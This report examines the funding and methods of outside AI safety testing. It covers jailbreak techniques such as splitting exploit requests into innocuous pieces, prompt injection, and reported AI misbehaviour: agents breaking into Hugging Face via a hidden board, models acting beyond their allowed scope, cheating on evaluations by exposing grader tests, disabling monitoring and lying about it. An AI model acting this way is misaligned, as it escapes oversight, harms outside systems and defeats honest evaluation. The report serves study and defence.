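# Who Pays for AI Safety Testing: Misuse-Safeguard Testing and Loss-of-Control Evaluation

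## Two kinds of AI testing and the claim about who pays for them

Third-party evaluation is the testing of AI models by organisations other than the companies that build them. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, from developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Outside testers look for two broad kinds of danger. Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm, such as through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control is when AI systems act against human intent and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. A common claim is that clients pay for misuse tests, while loss-of-control tests depend on donations and public money, so some risks get too little testing.

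### What outside testers do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside testing by purpose. Some testers confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. Others apply methods of their own choosing, including deliberate attacks on a model's defences. Others provide expertise the developer lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist who helps design a test. None of this certifies that a model is safe, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science as too young for such certification.

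Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations in 75 system cards to their evaluators and funders, and found that 68% of the 519 evaluations it mapped were internal. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and risks, and it is where most readers learn about outside testers' work. Outside testers also publish separately, sometimes with the same text. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, drafted a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model released in November 2026. Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final version, which appeared both in the system card and on METR's website. At the top of the page, METR disclosed this arrangement and that it worked under an unpaid agreement.

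An outside evaluation usually begins when a company either opts in or commissions the test and pays for it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A developer can therefore want a test and cooperate with it without paying for it. The developer also largely decides what the tester may see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems.

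### Safeguards, misuse capability and loss of control

In safeguard testing, the tester tries to make a model or its filters fail so that the developer can fix the weakness. The filters are often classifiers, separate models that scan a conversation and block harmful exchanges. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or a web page, and a model acting for an innocent user follows it while summarising the inbox or reading the page.

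Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a detailed example. The two products share the same underlying model, and Fable has the stricter safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a contracted tester, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce an exploit, meaning working attack code, for a publicly documented software flaw. The testers never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 candidate breaks. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten produced an exploit, after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. The developer learns from this which disguises get through and how much labour they take.

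A misuse-capability evaluation measures how much a model could help an attacker, regardless of what its safeguards might block. Anthropic turned the safeguards off for its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5.1 because what the underlying model can do matters most to its risk assessment. The security firm Irregular did comparable work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. The testers give the model a goal they can verify, such as gaining forbidden access, but they don't plant a flaw or hint at how to reach the goal. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest class. While working on the challenges, Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database system. A high score shows the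 developer how strong the model's safeguards need to be, rather than identifying a flaw in the model to patch.

Loss-of-control evaluation covers several kinds of tests and the assessments that testers base on them. Autonomy evaluations measure how long or complex a task a model can complete without human help. AI research acceleration evaluations measure how much AI systems speed up AI development. Scheming-propensity evaluations test whether a model tends to covertly pursue goals that neither its developer nor its user intended.

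METR's work on Mythos 5.1 is testing of the research-acceleration kind and has little in common with an attack on a filter. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. It also had scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR ran three tasks: an open-ended research project with a written report, a constrained version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly, and a set of problems in conceptual argument. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier Claude models in the training contest, which provides plentiful feedback and has a numerical goal, but stayed below expert level on the other two tasks, which require judgement. METR concluded that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

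The link from that result to loss of control is indirect. METR argues on its mission page that people could lose control of systems broadly more capable than themselves, and that events could move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger was obvious. Models that do AI research could bring that moment closer. Anthropic also worries that automated research could lead to very fast progress in a field such as weapons development, which could upset the balance of power between states even if every model behaved as its makers intended.

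### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most of the examples so far concern capability, which is what a system can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes propensity as what a system tends to do. The two need different measurements. In the simplest standard model of capability, a system of ability θ has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)) of passing a task of difficulty b, so more ability always raises the chance of success. But a stronger propensity is not always better, because an agent needs some risk aversion to avoid being reckless, while too much makes it useless.

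*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes a "bilogistic" model, in which each task has a lower and an upper bound and the chance of a good outcome is highest when the system's tendency falls between them. Its four test cases were risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. These are all far from scheming, which suggests how young the field is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) made the broader point that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

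Capability evidence is the more convenient kind for a safety argument when it is available. If a model cannot carry out a long project alone, its tendencies on long projects hardly matter. But this argument only works if there are tasks the model fails. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. When capability tests can rule out less, a safety argument has to rely more on evidence about what the model tends to do and whether people could catch and stop it.

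Tests of GPT-6 Astra provide examples of such evidence. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra took actions outside its assigned scope in a minority of cases, even when the task stated the scope explicitly. These actions included simulated attacks on a software supply chain. Apollo Research, a firm that specialises in testing AI models for scheming, found that Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

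Misuse testing can also measure propensity, such as how often a model refuses a criminal's requests. Anthropic gave 61 malicious coding prompts to Mythos 5.1, ten times each and without additional safeguards, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. A tester can therefore study capability or propensity in either kind of testing, so "misuse" is not a synonym for capability.

### Cyber skill as the hard case

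The boundary between misuse and loss of control is least clear in cybersecurity. A model that can find an unknown flaw and write an exploit for it is useful to a criminal, and the same skill would let an agent break out of the environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment".

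Incidents in the summer of 2026 illustrate this overlap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* recounts how several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in late July. The agents had organised the attack on a message board that they kept hidden. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the production systems of outside organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the machines running them did. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised real systems in Irregular's tests.

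No criminal was directing the models in Anthropic's three cases. The runs were meant to measure attack skill, but they produced evidence about models acting where nobody intended them to. Anthropic took that evidence into account when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its uncertainty after the recent incident disclosures.

The most workable rule is probably to sort tests by the question the tester set out to answer. By that rule, FrontierCyber is a misuse-capability evaluation because it is meant to measure offensive skill, while a study of whether an agent stays within its permitted scope is a loss-of-control evaluation. The categories still overlap, because a developer that buys a cyber test also gets some evidence about loss of control. Anyone who counts that evidence generously will find more paying demand for loss-of-control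 work than someone who counts only tests of autonomy, research acceleration and scheming.

### The main testers

Five organisations recur in system cards and in arguments about funding:

- Gray Swan is a company founded by AI researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and backed by venture investors. It sells adversarial testing and security software, as Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* sets out.
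- Irregular is a private company that began in 2023 as Pattern Labs Inc., according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It tests models both for their potential in cyberattacks and for their resistance to attack.
- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that runs mainly on donations and studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents.
- Apollo Research studies scheming. It became a public benefit corporation in 2026, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and Apollo Research's *About Apollo* also advertises a tool for monitoring AI agents.
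- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023. Its programme covers misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards.

An organization's legal form does not reliably indicate which type of risk it works on. Apollo is a company that works on loss of control. The Institute works on both misuse and loss of control. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes the Institute testing the safeguards of an OpenAI model, though the Institute could not verify the final configuration before release.

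### The claim in four premises

With "misuse testing" standing for safeguard testing and misuse-capability evaluation together, the claim about money comes apart into four statements:

1. Commercial testers work on what clients buy.
2. Clients buy misuse testing and do not buy loss-of-control evaluation.
3. Loss-of-control evaluation therefore depends on donors and governments.
4. This dependence leaves some risks under-tested.

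Each of these can be wrong on its own. The first, about how firms behave, may not hold because a firm can spend some of its investors' money on research that no client ordered.

Paying demand means that a client is willing to pay a tester for a specified test out of its own budget. METR's unpaid evaluation of Mythos 5.2 does not support the second claim, because METR does not accept money from AI companies and so the lack of payment does not show whether Anthropic would have paid. Apollo's contracts are more informative than METR's because Apollo is a loss-of-control evaluator that accepts developers' money.

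Even if the first two premises hold, the third does not quite follow. A company could fund research on scheming with revenue from a monitoring product. Developers can also give free model access or computing credits instead of money, and METR makes heavy use of free tokens from the companies it evaluates. This support doesn't pay salaries, but it means donors and governments don't bear the whole cost.

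The fourth premise is about coverage: which risks testers examine, for which developers, how often and with what access. It follows from the other three only if donors and governments give too little money, give it too unreliably, or direct it to the wrong places. With generous donors, it would be false even if the other three were true. It could also be true for reasons unrelated to money, if testers mainly lack access to internal systems or people with the right skills. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* describes all visible outside testing as thin, so misuse may also be under-tested, even though clients pay for that work.

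## What commercial firms sell: jailbreak, misuse and cyber testing

The basic commercial product is the red-team engagement, in which a client hires outsiders to attack its AI system under agreed rules and report what worked. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, divides the work into eight phases, from planning to remediation, in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026). Firms that sell the service follow much the same order.

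### A safeguard test from scope to retest

Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* describes an engagement as starting with a threat model, in which the tester and client work out which risks matter most to the client and which parts of the system an attacker could reach. For an AI agent, those parts include the model, its filters, the tools it can use and the documents it retrieves. The tester and client also agree on what the tester may do.

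Scale AI, which tests models for developers, businesses and public bodies, also defines failure before testing begins. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes two documents the company writes first. One is a taxonomy of eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The other is a set of scoring rules, without which two reviewers can disagree about whether anything went wrong in the same conversation.

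The kind of access testers need depends on what they are testing. To test safeguards, they need the model with the same filters that real users will meet. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that every model on Arena, the firm's public contest platform, has its guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes with the guardrails off, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. For agents, the firm builds simulated environments and first attacks them itself to see whether a model could escape.

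During the attack phase, human testers vary their approach over many turns, while automated tools run known attacks in bulk. Skilled testers combine both methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write software that reapplied the pattern at every turn.

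The meaning of a test result depends heavily on the number of attempts. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke a safeguard 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of attempts, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rate ran from 0.3% for the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one break in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attacker would then need about six attempts for an even chance of breaking the easiest model and about 230 for the hardest. Real attempts aren't independent, since people reuse what works, but the calculation shows why a finding of "no jailbreak found" is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the testers made. OpenAI therefore wants outside testers to report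 the attempts, computing budget and time they used.

Scoring is difficult, particularly in cybersecurity, where a defender and a criminal may ask for the same thing. Scale's graders first judge what the user was asking for from the prompt alone, because a harmless answer makes the prompt look innocent. They then read the answer and judge how far it moved the user towards causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. The two scores together set the severity. For example, a working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user had named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so they treat three partial answers that add up to a tool as if the model had provided the complete tool. This rule addresses Trajectory Labs' tactic of splitting up a job when it tested Fable 5.1.

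A model can also fail by refusing too much. A developer who asks how a port scanner works has a legitimate need, and a refusal protects nobody if another model will answer. Oathout and colleagues tested six models on 1,849 misuse prompts and found that the most permissive, an open-weight model that anyone can download, gave a harmful answer 44% of the time. The closed frontier models all did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%.

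At the end, the client receives an executive summary, transcripts its engineers can use to reproduce the attacks, severity ratings, a ranked list of fixes and the raw data. The client might then retrain the model, adjust a filter or take a tool away from the agent. Retests are cheap because the testers can rerun the attacks in the transcripts, then look for variations that get around the fix.

### Why the work repeats

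The results of a retest apply only to the configuration that the testers attacked. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3Cs of AI Red Teaming* argues that testing should be continuous because each round of further training changes the security of the application built on the model. The company sells continuous testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

Attacks change as well. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that when the company opened Arena in September 2024, most products were chatbots, and clever contestants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust. But many products are now agents that browse the web, which exposes them to prompt injection, and a clean result from the chatbot period is almost no evidence about that risk.

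This makes a subscription possible. Gray Swan's *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack* offers both fixed-scope projects and continuous automated testing, which runs within a client's software development process like any other test suite. It also advertises long-term research partnerships, managed bounty programmes and contests built around a client's model.

Most firms don't publish their prices. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compared 16 tools and found only one commercial vendor with public prices, Enkrypt AI, which charges $149 or $1,499 a month for its paid plans. Ten of the 16 are open source, including tools from Nvidia and Microsoft, and one of the most popular, Promptfoo, now belongs to OpenAI. With so much free software, a firm probably can't charge much for running known attacks, but it can charge for new attacks and for people who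 are good at inventing them.

### Gray Swan's loop

Gray Swan's three products are designed around a supply of new attacks. On Arena, people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. The firm uses more than a million records of their attacks to train the models behind its other two products. Shade is an automated attacker that a client runs against its own system before release. Cygnal is a filter that watches a system in use and blocks dangerous behaviour. Gray Swan says in *Close the AI Attack Surface* that Cygnal defends against every vulnerability Shade finds.

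Developers help pay for Gray Swan's contests. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for a prompt-injection contest in the autumn of 2026, and Gray Swan also names OpenAI and the UK institute as sponsors of major contests. The firm has paid out more than $1 million in prizes since 2024. Developers learn how their models fail, and Gray Swan gets attack data it can use in products for banks, software companies and others that deploy agents.

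The loop depends on people, and they are getting harder to find. The top contestant on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. But attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. The community still numbers about 15,000, but he said it would be shrinking if the firm weren't working to keep people engaged. The relaunched Arena has beginner challenges and training certificates, and the best performers can join paid client work.

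In May 2026 Gray Swan announced a $40 million funding round led by two venture capital firms, Wing and Madrona. It reported more than 20 customers among AI developers and other large companies, and citations in 11 recent system cards, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It gave no revenue figure. The citations are evidence that developers use its tests, but they don't prove that developers pay for them, since developers also cite METR's unpaid work. According to the announcement, the data company Snowflake invested through its venture arm and also builds Gray Swan's protection into its platform as a partner.

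Gray Swan tests for more than misuse. Its public tracker, which covers 78 models, has a "loss of control" category with a reward hacking benchmark that measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. In results from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The benchmark is a propensity evaluation from a commercial firm, but its existence doesn't show that a client ordered it.

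### Irregular and the price of difficulty

Irregular sells cyber evaluations. Developers are largely buying test environments, with networks, software and targets realistic enough to show what a model could do in an attack. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) describes the company as saving developers from needing hundreds of security staff to test by hand.

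A buyer can't interpret a pass rate on such tests without knowing how hard they were. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a method for rating the difficulty of a hacking challenge from 0 to 10. An evaluator who knows the solution rates four things: how hard the code is to read, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard it is to exploit, and how much specialist knowledge is needed. The formula that combines these ratings works roughly like a maximum, so one very hard part makes the whole challenge hard. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve a challenge rated below 4, while a challenge rated 7 or more requires an expert. Developers can therefore use the ratings to describe a model's skill in terms of human skill.

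Irregular checked the method against 16 challenges from a 2023 Australian hacking competition. SOLVE scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge, on a logarithmic scale, and about 72% of the variation in the time to the first solution. That is a good fit for a small sample. Irregular acknowledges that experts may rate the same challenge differently, and that what is difficult for a person may not be difficult for a model. The evaluator must also know the flaw in advance, so the method probably can't score challenges without a planted flaw, like those in FrontierCyber.

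In 2026 the firm extended the method to whole operations, because models had begun to chain many small tasks together. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* adds four skills to the original two of finding and exploiting flaws: reconnaissance, avoiding detection, deceiving people, and planning. Evaluators divide an operation into steps and rate every skill except planning at each step. A step's score is ln(Σe^c − (n − 1)), where c is each skill's rating and n is the number of skills. Two skills rated 3.0 combine to 3.7 rather than 6, because difficulty rises roughly exponentially with the score. The same formula combines the steps, and planning can then add as many as two points to the total. When Irregular applied this to a public reconstruction of methods used by APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the hardest step scored 3.4 and the full operation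 5.4, so by this measure a model that can do every step might still fail the operation.

This kind of scoring system also helps the firm that owns it, because customers who use it for one model have a reason to use it for the next. Irregular (2025) said that Anthropic had used SOLVE to vet the cyber risks of Claude 4 and that the UK government also used it.

The same announcement, from September 2025, disclosed $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and "millions in annual revenue". Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* split the funding into a first round, with $30 million from Sequoia, and a second of about $50 million a few weeks later. The founders told Calcalist they had revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic.

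A year later the firm had grown from 25 employees to 50. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported a new funding round, not yet final, led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) quoted an unnamed source who put the previous valuation at $450 million. Omer Nevo, the firm's co-founder and chief technology officer, said that its work for the big developers had expanded and that it had lost no clients over the summer's incidents.

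### Bounties: payment per finding

A developer that hires a red team pays for the testers' effort, whether or not they find anything. Under a bounty programme, the developer pays only for valid reports, so researchers bear the financial risk of finding nothing.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, alongside its existing bounty for ordinary security flaws. A prompt injection qualifies only if the attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. This threshold presumably keeps OpenAI's staff from spending time on attacks that worked by chance. It also excludes attacks that would worry a defender. A criminal who plants an instruction on a busy web page can do harm with a success rate of one in ten, because many agents will read it.

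OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI pays for those in occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers must apply to take part. The public programme does cover leaks of proprietary information, ways around account restrictions, and other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the harm is plausible and material. That last provision does not require an attacker, so a report of an agent doing damage on its own initiative might earn a reward. OpenAI would then be paying, on a small scale, for evidence about loss of control.

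### Governments as customers

UK procurement records give the clearest view of prices. In early 2024 the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, hired Pattern Labs (now Irregular) for cyber evaluation and safeguards work. According to the notice on Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement site, the contract was worth £195,434 when awarded. Officials raised the value to £293,151 when they extended the work to late April.

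Two larger contracts with the firm followed, both running from September 2024 to June 2025. One, worth £459,000 and headed "Accessible Cyber Attacks" in Contracts Finder (2024), was for tests to detect whether models raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. The other, worth £459,875, was for safeguards research. Contracts Finder (2024) lists its expected products as new attacks on frontier systems, defences against them, and sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Pattern Labs was to supply a research team that would meet an institute researcher every week.

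According to Contracts Finder (2024), the institute also hired Faculty, a British AI company, to map the ways into selected closed AI systems and the safeguards in place. The contract was worth £298,630 and ran from November 2024 to March 2025.

The three Pattern Labs contracts total about £1.2 million over some 16 months, although actual payments may have been lower because three months of the safeguards contract were optional. This is little money by the standards of government procurement, but it made the government a substantial customer for a company that still had only 25 employees in 2025.

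### What each buyer wants

Model developers want to find weaknesses before release and to have evidence for the safety claims they publish. OpenAI asks for the strongest credible attack within a stated budget, a description of the exact configuration tested, and checks for anything that could distort the score, such as a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. Its playbook covers capabilities and safeguards but does not settle how outsiders should evaluate a model's propensities.

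Companies that deploy AI usually haven't built the model and can't retrain it. They worry about a customer-service agent leaking data or following a stranger's instructions, while help with biological weapons is a remote concern for most of them. Gray Swan markets to firms launching their first AI product, start-ups that need outside validation to show boards and customers, and teams preparing for an audit. The last two groups are buying the report as well as the testing. Companies deploying AI also need protection while the system is running, so Gray Swan sells them Cygnal as well as tests.

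Governments want knowledge that applies beyond one company's product. Under its contracts, the UK paid for test suites, datasets and advice that the institute could use on any developer's models, and for help building its own expertise. Nevo told Globes that Irregular also works with governments on keeping human control over models that behave unpredictably. If governments pay for that work, they are funding something closer to loss-of-control research, but the four UK contracts describe misuse and safeguards.

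### Investment and revenue

The large sums in this market come from investors, and they reflect what investors expect clients to pay in future. Irregular had raised $80 million, but its "millions" in annual revenue most naturally means less than ten million dollars, which would put the money raised at more than eight times yearly sales. *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*, by Kovacs, reports the revenue figure as the company's own claim. The jump in valuation from $450 million to a prospective $1.5 billion also reflects investors' expectations, and sales may have grown much less.

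Developers have put up prize money for misuse testing, OpenAI offers rewards for findings, and the UK government has signed contracts with public prices, so the evidence that clients pay for this work doesn't rest on venture capital. The size of the demand is still unknown. Neither Gray Swan nor Irregular has published accounts that separate testing for developers from products for other businesses. If most of the growth comes from filters and monitoring for companies that deploy AI, the market for tests of frontier models could be much smaller than the funding rounds suggest.

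## What it takes to test for loss of control

Loss-of-control evaluators usually have to estimate something they can't observe directly, such as how long a project a model could finish alone or what it would do if it believed nobody was watching. In misuse testing, by contrast, the transcript of a successful jailbreak shows what went wrong. Loss-of-control evaluators therefore need harder tasks and more information from the developer, and some questions take months of work inside the company to answer.

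### Autonomy: measuring tasks in human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure of autonomy, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's speed, so a model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

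To measure a model's time horizon, METR has people with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, records how often it succeeds, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the same shape as the standard capability model, with the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty. If people need time t and the model's horizon is h, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where k controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

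A model with a long time horizon can still be quite unreliable. Suppose a model passes 80% of the tasks that take people one hour and 20% of those that take 16 hours. Those results fit a curve with k = 1 that crosses 50% at four hours, which is the model's time horizon. But anyone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time can only give it tasks that take people an hour or less.

Horizons have grown quickly. Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This growth makes the method expensive to maintain because the estimate requires tasks that the model fails. If three experts each attempted a 40-hour task, METR would need 120 hours of skilled labour to time that one task.

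METR can test a released model without its developer's help, as it did with several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The developer's cooperation matters when the model is unreleased or its reasoning is hidden. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, access to the raw reasoning, a guide to running the model in OpenAI's coding software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

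Even with this access, METR could not get a reliable number. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
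|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Seven months earlier, it had been able to place GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes, with a best estimate of 162 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

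The terms of access also limit how independent such a test can be. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR said that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

METR's more recent pre-deployment evaluations rely less on a single horizon figure. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Software tasks with clear pass marks can easily miss such faults of judgement.

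METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 in September and tested it on five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess alignment, meaning whether the model's goals and behaviour match its developer's intentions. In November, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. For a broader view, it referred readers to a separate study based on much more internal information. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found that public models' AI R&D capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

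METR has not published what a single pre-deployment evaluation costs, how many staff hours it takes or how many tokens it uses. Tokens are the units of text by which developers measure and bill model use.

### AI research acceleration: eleven weeks at Anthropic

Unlike a time horizon, which is a property of a model, research acceleration is a property of a company. Asking the company's staff how much AI speeds up their work gives only weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument in its February 2026 risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

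METR therefore looked for a change in what the company produced. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a person-year. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

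The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

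Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

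Attributing the speed-up to AI is harder than measuring it, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors probably more important in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

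These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5, in which the company wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI. The conflict may be smaller than it looks. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. METR's uncertainty also covers values well above and below 2.

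METR partly disagreed with Anthropic's August risk report. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also said the public report understated the acceleration.

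Readers can check only part of the case for these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than silent editing, but the public still has to trust METR's reading of material that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

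### Scheming propensity: scenarios and reasoning traces

An evaluator can't just ask a model whether it schemes, because a capable schemer would appear aligned, as Apollo Research points out. Apollo builds situations in which scheming would benefit the model and watches what it does.

Apollo based its early scenarios on three conditions for scheming, which Meinke names in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*: the model must pursue a goal, understand its own situation, and be able to conclude that deception would serve the goal. The evaluators give the model a task, tools, and material to read that shows its developers want something different. They also leave it an opportunity to scheme, such as access to the system that monitors it. "In-context" means that the model gets its goal and learns of the conflict during the test instead of in training. In these experiments, Claude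 3 Opus disabled monitoring when it had a misaligned goal. When evaluators questioned o1 afterwards, it lied about its actions more than 85% of the time.

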